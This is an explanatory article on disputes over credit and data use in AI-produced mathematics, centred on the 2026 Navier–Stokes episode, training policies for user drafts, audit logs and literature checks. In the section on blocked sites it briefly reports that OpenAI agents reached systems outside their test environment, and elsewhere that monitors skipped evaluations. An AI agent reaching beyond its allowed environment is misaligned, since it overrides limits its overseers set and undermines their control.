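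The system is unlikely to have had direct access to the unpublished result, which Horizons reports the team had withheld because of a pending patent. The match is weak evidence of copying, because a good system with the 2023 paper and a well-chosen question had a reasonable chance of proposing the same mechanism without seeing the result. The best explanation is a shared source, the team's own earlier work, with some help from the way the team framed the question.

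Gottweis, Weng and colleagues write that the system "independently" proposed the mechanism. That is fair if it means the system didn't see the experimental result, but it isn't independent discovery in the strict sense, because the system had access to the team's earlier work.

Nobody lost credit in this test, because the Imperial researchers had set it up themselves. But a rival laboratory could have given a similar system the 2023 paper, asked the same question, and published the mechanism first. The laboratory would then have needed to cite that paper. The Imperial team would have had good reason to wonder whether its unpublished result had leaked, and couldn't have determined this from the similarity alone.

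## Unpublished work, user data and the Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had to ask whether their unpublished work had leaked. They had spent most of a year on equations for fluid flow, with help from several AI models, and had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Before they published their results, OpenAI told them that its own model had proved a closely related theorem. Buckmaster asked whether the model had seen the drafts or trained on them. OpenAI denied that the model had seen them, but its answer about training came later and changed within two days.

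### From a private draft to a later model

Suppose a mathematician pastes an unpublished draft containing a new trick into an AI product. The trick can help a later model only if the company is allowed to use the conversation, selects it for training, and trains on it in a way that preserves the trick.

Whether the company may use the draft depends first on the type of account. ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans share conversations for training by default, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* The Business, Enterprise and Edu plans don't, and neither does the API, which connects customers' own software to the models. Organizations can still choose to share data, according to another OpenAI help page. So OpenAI may be free to train on the draft if Reyes pastes it into a personal account, but not if she uses a university account that hasn't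 opted in to sharing.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* listed ChatGPT, Sora and Operator as examples of services for individuals. An undated copy of the page listed ChatGPT and Codex. Both lists are only examples, so the March version's omission of Codex doesn't mean that OpenAI treated it differently.

Reyes can switch off the setting "Improve the model for everyone," but this protects only new conversations. If she pastes the draft in April and changes the setting in June, OpenAI may still train on the April conversation. She could also use a temporary chat, which OpenAI doesn't train on while it remains temporary, according to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. If she clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, however, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if she has opted out.

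Before training, the company may remove names and other personal details. "Reyes's Lemma 4: damp every third layer" might become "[name]'s Lemma 4: damp every third layer," which keeps the technique but no longer shows whose it was. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher, points out that a de-identified conversation can still contain an original strategy, a sequence of lemmas or the main obstacles to solving a problem.

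The company also has to select conversations for training. Most chats would teach a model little mathematics, so long technical sessions with an expert could be especially attractive. But a filter might discard them because a draft full of false starts looks like poor text. Reyes cannot find out whether the sessions were selected or discarded.

What the model learns depends on the kind of training. If the company trains it to predict the text of the draft, it may learn the trick itself, especially if Reyes pasted versions of the draft into dozens of sessions. The company could instead turn her question into a practice problem and reward the model for solving it, which needn't teach the model her solution. If the company uses only her ratings of the answers, even less of the mathematics reaches the model. OpenAI's phrase "de-identified data derived from their usage" is broad enough to cover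 all three kinds of training.

Anthropic's rules for personal accounts are similar. It may train on chats and coding sessions if users allow it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* Users once had to opt in, but under terms from 2025 they have to opt out, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic first scheduled the privacy policy change for September 28, 2025, then postponed it to October 8. Even after a user opts out, Anthropic may use conversations it has flagged for safety review, including to train models for its safeguards team.

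Anthropic's opt-out seems to reach further back than OpenAI's. MPGone's *Does Anthropic train on your data?* reports that once a user opts out, Anthropic won't use their old or new chats for future training, though it can't withdraw data from a run that has already started. If training is left on, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years. If Reyes had used Claude, opting out in June would have kept her April conversation out of training runs that started later.

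Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains that models learn patterns and don't store text like a database. This is less reassuring for a mathematician with an unpublished draft than it may be for someone who typed in an address, because a model could learn a new mathematical technique as a pattern without storing the draft's text.

### What each side proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

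∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f,  with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an external force, such as the push of a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small bit of fluid. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid keeps its volume. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations. A flow "blows up" if its speed grows without limit in finite time.

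Blow-up would be easy to produce if any force were allowed. One could choose a flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equation and define the force f as whatever balances the two sides. But f would then usually become infinite too. The prize problem requires a smooth force, without jumps or spikes, so the huge terms in the equation must cancel almost perfectly, leaving a smooth remainder.

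Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the strategy behind this approach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to techniques in Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. They combine an infinite sequence of flows, called layers, into a flow that blows up even though no single layer does.

Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough. Similarly, infinitely many smooth waves, each half as high and half as long as the one before, add up to a curve so jagged that it has no slope at any point. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. The remaining step was to build a similar cascade with a smooth force.

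| Who | Equations | Viscosity | External force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, 2023 | A version of Euler | None | Rough |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge, 2026 | Euler in three dimensions | None | Smooth |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Euler in three dimensions | None | None |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Navier–Stokes in three dimensions | Yes | Smooth |

Buckmaster and Alpöge also proved blow-up for two related systems, which describe fluid seeping through a porous material and fluid driven by differences in density. They believed they had a result for Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but the Lean check was unfinished.

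OpenAI's Euler flow blows up without an external force, so in that respect the result is stronger than a blow-up that needs one. Buckmaster wrote that the unfinished work with weakened viscosity suggested a path to the unforced Euler result, so he and Alpöge evidently didn't have it yet.

The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Versions A and B require a proof that flows without an external force always stay smooth. Versions C and D require a flow that breaks down, and they permit a smooth external force. OpenAI's proof settles C and D.

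### From the breakthrough to the announcements

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blow-up for Euler with a smooth force |
| August 22 | They verify the proof in Lean |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears the rumor and launches its agents |
| September 3 | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the launch |
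| September 6 | The Lean check finishes, and Buckmaster has two calls with OpenAI |
| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish shortly before midnight |
| September 8 | OpenAI announces its proof |
| September 9 | OpenAI issues a stronger denial about training |

Buckmaster said in his email that a rumor was circulating, that his work with Alpöge was a private collaboration and that they would post it soon. He did not name the equations or the method. The mathematician at OpenAI replied the same day that details would help to avoid competing, and offered computing power. Buckmaster asked to talk the following week.

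By the time of the calls on September 6, OpenAI had its proof. Buckmaster wrote that OpenAI first showed him a prompt and told him that the model had received only the problem statement. During the calls, he learned that a whole team had worked on the problem, starting with easier ones, and that someone had used Codex to write the prompt. These details help explain why he didn't accept a general assurance, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI used his drafts.

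According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Buckmaster also accused the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck of wanting Alpöge removed as an author because he worked for Anthropic, and of threatening Buckmaster's career. Bubeck denied trying to remove Alpöge from his own work and apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career.

### Direct access to the drafts

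The most serious possibility is that someone at OpenAI, or one of its agents, read the pair's Codex sessions. OpenAI denied this in its announcement, writing that its researchers and agents had not seen any of the pair's work before its release. Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had run on high-security computers without live web access.

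These statements come from an interested party, but some other evidence supports them. When Bubeck first wrote to Alpöge, he offered the pair "all the academic accolades for this historic result." OpenAI still thought the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, whereas anyone who had read their drafts would probably have known that the result was about Euler. OpenAI also offered to show the pair all its prompts, which would have been risky if the prompts contained the pair's ideas.

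It is harder for outsiders to rule out access by an agent. OpenAI wrote that it monitored and isolated the agents throughout. But Brown acknowledged that the company's monitors used to run only on released products, not during evaluations, and The Next Web noted that no monitoring system had caught an earlier incident. Complete run logs would be better evidence than a general description of the safeguards.

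There is no comparable evidence that anyone did read the drafts. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the head of a software company who claimed that AI labs read users' chats and copy their ideas "every day." He was not involved in the project, and the quotation contains no evidence. Buckmaster, by contrast, wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the data and added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

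### Training on the pair's data

Buckmaster reported that OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. Two days later, OpenAI conceded in its announcement that it could not rule out an indirect effect through de-identified data, though it called this unlikely.

On September 9, the company told The New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" to have influenced the system, "including training." This denial is much stronger than the company's first answer and explicitly covers training. The two-month period began in early July, so it includes the August 15 breakthrough and everything that followed.

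It doesn't cover the earlier part of the project or anything Alpöge typed in. Buckmaster described most of that year as slow work on the literature and preliminary results. By about early August, this work had produced a blow-up with a smooth force for fluid in a porous material. Drafts from before July may therefore have contained some of the ideas for making a force smooth, the missing step in the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

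A company could be certain about the last two months if, for example, it had stopped adding user conversations to the training data before July. The denial would then be convincing for the Euler proof but would not cover older drafts. Reporters would need the cutoff date to know whether this was the case.

Knowing that training started on August 28 doesn't establish that date. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that a "step change" in the model's performance helped inspire the launch on September 1. Four days is very short for training a leading model from scratch, so the run probably began with an existing model that had learned from older data. The short interval still makes it unlikely that a proof from mid-August was collected, de-identified and selected in time.

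It is also unclear whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the sessions. Buckmaster wrote that he paid a large OpenAI bill from his research funds, but this doesn't show which plan he had. The Next Web listed three things that would help settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether the data was eligible for training, and the agents' logs. The pair could easily provide the first.

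Even if some drafts were in the training data, they may have had no effect on the proof. One project is a tiny part of what a large model learns from, and OpenAI's model had to solve a harder problem than the pair had solved. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, September 13, 2026) concluded that no evidence proved the private work had trained the model, but that OpenAI's rules for personal accounts made it technically plausible. That fairly summarizes the evidence from that week. The September 9 denial makes the recent drafts a very unlikely source, but the older ones remain possible.

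### What the rumor was worth

The rumor is the only one of these influences that OpenAI has confirmed. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had heard Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem and was "curious if ours could do it too."

A rumor of this kind is valuable even if it contains no mathematics. If a serious attempt at a famous problem costs $3 million and a company thinks it has a 2% chance of success, it would expect to spend an average of $150 million per problem solved. If the company then believes a rumor that current models can solve the problem, it might raise its estimate to 20%, which lowers the average to $15 million. The probabilities are invented, but the cost is realistic, since Bubeck estimated that the computing for Navier–Stokes cost several million dollars.

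The rumor seems to have influenced whether and when OpenAI made its attempt more than how it did so. The company launched its agents on every open Millennium problem and a few others. It gives a different reason for its later focus on Navier–Stokes, which is that nearly 100 agents had solved unforced Euler in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. The agents produced roughly 300 billion tokens on all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes.

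A rumor that also reveals the method saves much more work. The anonymous Belgian essay considers whether OpenAI learned that a direction most researchers had neglected was about to succeed. Buckmaster wrote that Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI, but he didn't say what the information was. OpenAI was wrong about which problem the pair had solved, which suggests that it didn't know much. Someone could still have heard one useful word, such as "forcing," without knowing which equations it applied to.

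OpenAI disclosed the rumor and named Buckmaster and Alpöge in its announcement, so readers know that their work helped prompt the effort. It also acknowledged that they were first on forced Euler. But the disclosure doesn't remove the concern about fairness, because a company with 10,000 agents could overtake the pair while they turned their proof into a readable paper. They had planned to spend weeks on the writing, but published early after word of their progress got out, and one of them apologized that the Euler paper was "AI slop."

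### Was a forced proof a "bright red flag"?

Buckmaster was suspicious mainly because OpenAI told him that its proof used a smooth force. He saw this as "a bright red flag" because he and Alpöge had quietly chosen the same route, and he knew of almost nobody else working on it. He argued that a model wouldn't find that route within a few days from the problem statement alone.

The part about other researchers is well supported. Most of the field was using computer simulations to look for a blow-up and then proving that the errors were small enough. Quanta describes Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba as oddballs because they worked without computers. If OpenAI's agents had followed the most popular method, they would have used simulations instead.

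But versions C and D permit a force, and some groups of agents received only those versions, so the agents didn't have to guess that a force might help. An agent that had to find a breakdown under version C would naturally consider what a force could do. It could also read the published papers on forcing in its stored copy of the web, and it may have learned about them in training.

The chance that a search tries a neglected method also rises with the number of agents. If each agent independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of trying the method, the chance that at least one does is about 10% among 100 agents and more than 99.99% among 10,000. Agents that share a model don't choose independently, and trying a method is only a start, but a large search is still much less likely than a few people to miss an unfashionable method.

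The order of events is also evidence against the method having leaked. Buckmaster himself says that people at OpenAI told him on the calls that they had started with the unforced problem. Forced Euler would have been an easier target for a team that knew about the pair's forced Euler proof, but OpenAI's agents solved unforced Euler.

OpenAI's account has a gap in the later stages, though. Handing out all four versions made the first prompts fairly neutral, but the company also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others. It acknowledges guiding the successful group this way. OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, and Bubeck added that his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and couldn't contribute meaningfully to the mathematics. Detailed guidance is therefore unlikely, but someone without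 that expertise could still have told the agents to concentrate on forcing. The follow-up prompts would show whether anyone did.

Descriptions of how similar the proofs are also seem to conflict. Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different," according to Axios, and OpenAI said in its announcement that the proofs differ significantly. In its report on Bubeck's briefing, Scientific American said that the Euler proofs used totally different methods but that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Both descriptions can be true if the two teams shared the general strategy of forcing but constructed different flows. Experts would have to compare the constructions in detail, especially any choices that don't follow from the problem or the earlier papers.

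A shared general strategy is weak evidence of copying when the problem permits that strategy and published papers explain it, so the likelihood ratio is probably not far above 1. The work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa best explains the similarity. Buckmaster credited them with the basic idea and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. As Popular AI points out, OpenAI's paper also places its construction in a line of research that includes theirs. The main text of the company's announcement doesn't name them.

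### Andreas Thom's two questions

The dispute reminded Andreas Thom of an answer he had received a month earlier. Thom's theorem with Gábor Kun was central to OpenAI's proof that a non-sofic group exists. In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, Thom (2026) reports that he and a colleague in Dresden had spent months discussing extensions of that work with ChatGPT. One topic was the "expander matching problem."

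After the announcement in August, Thom wrote to OpenAI's Mark Sellke and Bubeck, objecting to the claim of "no progress" in the past decade. Sellke agreed that the text needed revision. Thom also asked whether the ChatGPT conversations were part of the training data or accessible to the model while it reasoned. Sellke's full answer to that question was: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

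Thom let the matter rest until he read OpenAI's statement on Navier–Stokes, where the company distinguished access to user data from training on it. He then could no longer tell whether Sellke had denied both or only access. He now calls the answer "materially misleading," whatever Sellke intended. Sellke may have meant to deny both, but Thom had asked about them separately and could not tell from a one-line reply what OpenAI had checked.

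The timing doesn't rule out training on Thom's conversations. He switched off model training on June 29, and OpenAI released the proof about a month later. If he had used a personal account with the default setting, his earlier conversations would have remained eligible for training. He also points out that users can't check whether a company respects the setting.

There is some reason to suspect a connection. Thom's approach with Kun was not the main line of attack, because most hopes rested on methods from quantum games. The new part of OpenAI's proof was a way of matching separate expanders, which sounds close to the topic of the conversations. But anyone combining the two published theorems would have faced the same matching problem. Thom wrote that the techniques were public and that their use is not evidence that his conversations influenced the model.

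The conversations are also unlikely to have contained the solution. Thom wrote that he had never found the right setting to use his theorem so effectively, and he called the model's step "really clever." At most, the model could have learned from the chats that this approach was worth pursuing, or gained practice with the methods. That would contribute less than a proof, but it could still matter in a field where few people were trying the approach.

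Thom wants OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial, including the privacy settings, the relevant datasets and model versions, and the meaning of "de-identified data derived from usage." The request is reasonable because only OpenAI has these records. The company could tell Thom whether his account was eligible and whether any of his conversations were in a training set without making anyone's chats public. That may be difficult if de-identification has removed the link to his account, but OpenAI could still search for distinctive passages he supplies. As of September 10, OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026).

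### Are researchers holding back?

Researchers have reason to be more careful after these disputes, but there is little evidence that they now withhold work from AI tools. *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report on an open letter by 25 Fields medalists, describes mathematicians who wonder whether their use of Codex contributed to OpenAI's newer models. The article warns that a lab that learns of a promising route can spend tens of millions of dollars to overtake the people who found it, which encourages secrecy. It gives no figures on how many people have changed their habits.

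*Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* reports that more than 1,000 mathematicians have pledged not to work for AI companies and to avoid using their models in research. If they keep the pledge, their drafts will stay out of these products. But the pledge followed OpenAI's mass release of mathematical results, and its supporters mainly want to preserve mathematics as a rewarding human activity. Not all of them necessarily signed out of concern for their data.

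Thom's decision to turn off training is a clearer example of someone limiting what a company may use, though he made it before either dispute. Researchers who want to keep using the tools can similarly work through an account that OpenAI excludes from training by default, use temporary chats, change the setting before they paste in a draft, and avoid rating the answers. These precautions take little effort, and they prevent most of the ways a draft could be used for training if the company keeps its promises.

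Account settings don't protect researchers from rumors about their work. OpenAI started work on Navier–Stokes because people were talking about an unpublished result. To prevent that, Buckmaster and Alpöge would have had to tell fewer colleagues or publish sooner. Mathematicians usually discuss unfinished work at seminars and by email, where others find errors and learn new methods. If a brief mention of recent progress can lead to a search by thousands of agents, these conversations become riskier, even for researchers who never type a draft into an AI product.

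## How developers check what an agent read and what was already known

Andreas Thom couldn't check OpenAI's one-line answer about his conversations because only the company had the records. Developers can make such questions easier to settle by preparing before a project starts. They can test a model on problems with no published solution, limit what the agent can read, and keep a full log of the run. Before announcing a result, they can search the literature for similar earlier work. Each check misses some of the ways human work can get into a result.

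### Problems without a published answer

If a solution isn't public, an agent can't retrieve it and a model can't have learned it from published text. First Proof, a test that 11 mathematicians set for AI systems in February 2026, relied on this. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*, the mathematicians chose ten problems from their own research, uploaded their proofs in encrypted form and gave AI systems about a week to solve the problems. The proofs were due to be decrypted just before midnight on February 13.

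Uploading the proofs before any AI answers came in also prevented anyone from later adjusting a human proof to look more or less like a machine's.

According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, a proof nearly identical to the one for the ninth problem already existed. An archived copy of a website belonging to Martin Hairer, one of the organizers, also contained a sketch of the proof for the first problem. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who wasn't involved, therefore slightly overstated the case when he said the problems couldn't be in any language model's training data.

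In the organizers' trials, AI models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only the ninth and tenth proofs were correct. The success on the ninth is poor evidence that a model can find such a proof by itself. A sketch for the first problem had been online, but the models failed to fill in its gaps.

The problems were lemmas, small theorems that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger result and seldom publish separately. It is hard to guarantee that a lemma is new, because even if a mathematician knows their own proof isn't public, someone else may have proved the same thing in the middle of a paper about another subject.

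Keeping the solutions secret also doesn't rule out human help during the test. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. They also asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like." It later published an appendix of prompts, but these "aim to simulate" the staff's exchanges with the model. An auditor would need the original messages to find out whether an expert's hint had entered a proof.

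The model was also still in training that week and solved more of the problems as training went on. This weakens the usual argument that a model older than a test can't have learned from public discussion of it, although the official proofs were still encrypted.

According to the newsletter article *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, a company that enters an unreleased model in the second round must provide code that runs in a secure cloud environment that the organizers control. Referees receive the AI solution and the human author's solution without names and grade them like journal submissions. These rules make it much harder for company staff to give the model a hint. The problems still have to be unpublished, because the rules don't reveal what the model learned in training.

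A test like First Proof measures what a model can do, but it can't show where a particular discovery came from. When an agent solves a famous open problem, decades of papers on it are usually public, and the agent has good reason to read them.

### Stored copies of the web and blocked sites

For research on open problems, developers can still limit which documents an agent retrieves. If agents search a stored copy of the internet, as OpenAI's did for Navier–Stokes, they can't retrieve preprints newer than the copy. But an idea from a newer preprint could still reach them through a prompt written by someone who has read it, or through a model trained on newer text.

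The important date is when the company copied the pages. A stored copy stays the same unless someone refreshes it. A search tool that filters live pages by date is less reliable, because a page first posted in 2019 may have changed last week.

The copy can help with crediting older predecessors, though it doesn't keep them out. After the run, an auditor can search the same copy to see whether a predecessor was there and how easy it was to find. This is harder to reconstruct on the live web, where search rankings can change. Miller noticed his 2016 paper drop one place in the search results within an hour.

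Developers can also block particular sites. In a test on Erdős problems, for example, they might block Bloom's list, where people discuss solutions. The agent then can't open those pages, but it may still find the same argument in a preprint, a translation, lecture notes or the excerpt a search engine shows under a link.

Blocking a site suits tests better than research for publication. If an agent can't open a paper but its model learned the paper's method in training, the agent may use the method without having a page to cite. A sensible compromise would be to block the site while the agent works on the proof and unblock it for the literature check.

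These limits work only if the agent stays inside them. In 2026, OpenAI agents reached systems outside their test environment, so a list of approved tools doesn't establish what an agent could access. An auditor should also ask for network logs showing which addresses the agents' computers contacted.

### What a run log can settle

Suppose a machine-made proof depends on a lemma that someone later finds in a 2016 paper. An auditor can search the run log for the paper's title and web address, then find the first message that contains the lemma. The best evidence of where the lemma came from is what the agent had read and been told by that point.

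| What the log contains | What probably happened | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An agent opened the paper, then wrote the lemma | The agent took the lemma from the paper | Whether it would have found the lemma anyway |
| The paper appeared in search results, but no agent opened it | The agent may have learned the idea from an excerpt | How much the excerpt revealed |
| An agent wrote the lemma before any search | Retrieval didn't supply the lemma | Whether training did |
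| A person's prompt named the method | The person supplied the direction | Where the person got it |

This is manageable for one agent that works for a few hours. But an auditor who spent ten seconds on each of the 2.7 million Navier–Stokes messages would need 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work.

Reading a sample doesn't help much with finding something rare. If an outside idea entered in five of the 2.7 million messages, a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 2% chance of including any of them. A keyword search is fast and good at finding names, titles and web addresses, but it misses ideas that an agent has paraphrased. A language model could flag suspicious messages, though someone would have to estimate how many it missed.

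Working backwards from the finished proof is more practical. The auditor picks the few steps that matter most and traces each one to the message where it first appeared. This is difficult because OpenAI used Codex to collect insights from some groups of agents and pass summaries of them to others. Each summary can leave out which agent had an idea and which page that agent had read, so the auditor has to trace the idea back through every summary.

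The log also has to be complete and unaltered. A company can make it more credible by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint when the run ends, which is a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone later edited it. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the content, so the company could keep the log private until a dispute arises. However, the fingerprint can't prove that the company recorded everything.

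Even a perfect log doesn't show what the model learned before the run. A model may write the same sentence whether it remembers a lemma or works it out. An agent sometimes names a theorem's author in its reasoning, which is useful, but an agent that names nobody may still have learned the theorem from a paper. Complete logs could therefore confirm OpenAI's September statement that its agents hadn't seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts without showing whether the model had been trained on them.

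### How an automated novelty checker works

Logs help with questions about access. To find out whether a result was already known, developers need a literature check, and software can do much of it. Take the invented example of Okafor, who proposed shuffling factory jobs before assigning them to machines. Suppose an agent now writes a paper about hospitals that recommends "admission scrambling." A typical novelty checker would go through these steps:

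1. **Extract the claims.** A language model lists what the paper presents as new. Here, that is scrambling the order of the day's admissions before sending each patient to the emptiest ward, so that no ward overflows.
2. **Write queries.** The model turns the claim into searches such as "patient admission order randomization" and "hospital ward load balancing."
3. **Retrieve papers.** The software takes, say, the first 20 results for each query from a paper database.
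4. **Rank them by similarity.** The software converts the claim and each abstract into lists of numbers, a and b, that represent their meaning. It then scores each pair and keeps the top five papers.
5. **Compare.** A language model reads those five papers next to the claim and judges whether any of them already contains it.

A common score for the fourth step is

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

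The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. A paper on allocating hospital beds might score 0.82, while Okafor's might score 0.55 because it is about jobs and machines.

The language model in the last step might well recognize that patients correspond to jobs and wards to machines, but Okafor's paper is unlikely to reach it. The queries are all about hospitals, so they probably won't retrieve the paper, and if they do, the ranking will put it below the hospital papers. The detectors that missed copied methods in AI-written proposals had similar trouble with changed wording.

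Each step of the check can miss a predecessor, so the overall chance of a miss grows with every step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the queries retrieve the right paper 60% of the time, the ranking keeps it 70% of the time and the model recognizes it 90% of the time. The checker then finds only about 38% of predecessors. If 30% of all results have a predecessor, a result that passes the check still has about a 21% chance of having one. This example illustrates why finding a match is much stronger evidence than finding none.

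The checker could improve its queries by restating the claim without any field's vocabulary, for example as "items arrive one at a time and each goes to the least full container," and searching for it in computer science, logistics and statistics. It could also follow the reference lists of the papers it finds. Both steps produce more papers to read, most of them irrelevant.

Language models can be good at this kind of search. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems and noteworthy partial progress on ten others. At the end of October 2025, Bloom's list had 685 open problems out of 1,105. There is no way to count the published solutions that GPT-5 missed. An Erdős problem is also easier to search for than a step in a proof, because it has a short, exact statement.

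### Google DeepMind's 700 Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a large Google DeepMind study that included a literature check. Aletheia, a research agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language, attempted 700 problems listed as "Open" in Bloom's database. An AI verifier filtered the solutions, and human experts then judged whether the remaining ones were correct and whether they were new.

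Thirteen problems were left, fewer than 2% of the total. In the revised paper, the agent's solutions to five of them seem new, and the other eight already had solutions in the literature. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had kept their "Open" status "through obscurity rather than difficulty."

For some of the eight, Aletheia had written a correct proof, and human auditors later found an earlier solution. Feng and colleagues call this "independent rediscovery." They scanned the agent's reasoning logs for signs that it had read the earlier solution. This is a reasonable check, but it can't rule out that the model learned the solution in training, so "independent" is stronger than the evidence supports. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism" by AI, in which a model reproduces something it learned in training without anyone recognizing the source. This could happen even if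 the proof were correct, the log showed no sign of the source and the developers had no intention of copying.

One of the 13 problems changed category within a week. It concerns the "powerful part" of a number, which is what remains after removing every prime that divides the number only once. For example, the powerful part of 360 = 2³ · 3² · 5 is 2³ · 3² = 72. One of Erdős's questions was, in effect, whether the powerful part of n(n + 1)(n + 2) can exceed n² by an arbitrarily large factor.

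Aletheia showed that it can. The equation x² − 8y² = 1 has infinitely many whole-number solutions, and each gives a pair n = 8y² and n + 1 = x², such as 8 and 9 or 288 and 289. Both numbers equal their own powerful parts, so together they contribute slightly more than n². The agent then only had to show that n + 2 can be divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime.

The first version of the paper listed this among the questions the agent had answered, and described the solution as "certainly well-known to experts" and at the level of a graduate exercise. The revision a week later reclassified it as a rediscovery, though the proof was still correct.

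Aletheia's solution to another problem shows how much a new proof can owe to an old theorem. The problem concerns n points on a plane and how many different distances each point has to the others. Erdős asked, roughly, whether only a limited number of points can have a count below a fixed multiple of √n, however large n is. Aletheia took k of the points with the lowest counts and drew circles around them, one for each distance. Every other point then lies on k circles, one around each center. A theorem by János Pach and Micha Sharir limits how often points and circles can meet. If k were large enough, there would be more meetings than the theorem allows, so the answer is yes.

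Feng and colleagues call this "an immediate reduction to the literature" and still count it as the first correct solution, as far as they can tell. That seems fair, as long as the paper names Pach and Sharir prominently. The agent itself cited a 1992 theorem that the team couldn't find, and it gave the wrong exponents. The team traced the result to a 1998 paper and corrected the citation and the exponents. While they were writing, someone announced a solution by GPT-5.2 Pro that relied on a different theorem, published in 2021, so the two solutions needed to credit different people.

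The auditors made a smaller repair to a third solution. The agent had used a fact about certain sets without proving it or citing anyone, so they added a reference to a textbook. An automated check that only looked for earlier solutions to the whole problem would have missed both this omission and the false citation.

Even the number of new solutions isn't quite settled. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, repeats the figure of five, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts four. Novelty judgments about Erdős problems have often needed revision. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several of the problems, and another AI system formalized them in Lean. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, one of these problems turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.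 A novelty checker that searches only research articles would probably miss a contest question. Scientific American reported that, at about the same time, the start-up Axiom Math presented a proof that had come from a literature search.

The DeepMind study is still the best example of a published literature check on machine-made mathematics. The team reported the earlier results it found, corrected the agent's citations and changed its count when a result looked less new. But it had only 13 problems to discuss in detail.

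### What OpenAI disclosed about 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, two months after critics complained about missing credit in its ten August results, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The company wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It put the manuscripts in a public repository with protocols for revisions and citations, and committed to improving the citations in future releases. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had looked for earlier versions of the proofs' main steps.

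In *OpenAI Math Collection*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) quotes the repository's general warning that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." The warning concerns whether the results are correct, not whether they credit earlier work.

OpenAI disclosed much less about how the model found the proofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer point out in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that only ten of the 372 results come with their prompts, and only those ten have a summary of the model's attempts. OpenAI said that almost all the results came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). If so, publishing the other prompts would take little work and would show whether any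 of them suggested a method.

The summaries are weak evidence of where an idea came from. Leech and colleagues object that OpenAI calls them "reasoning traces" when they are compressed accounts of the attempts. Like the model-written companion to the August results, they can leave out an idea's source page. Unless OpenAI picked the ten at random, they also reveal little about the other 362.

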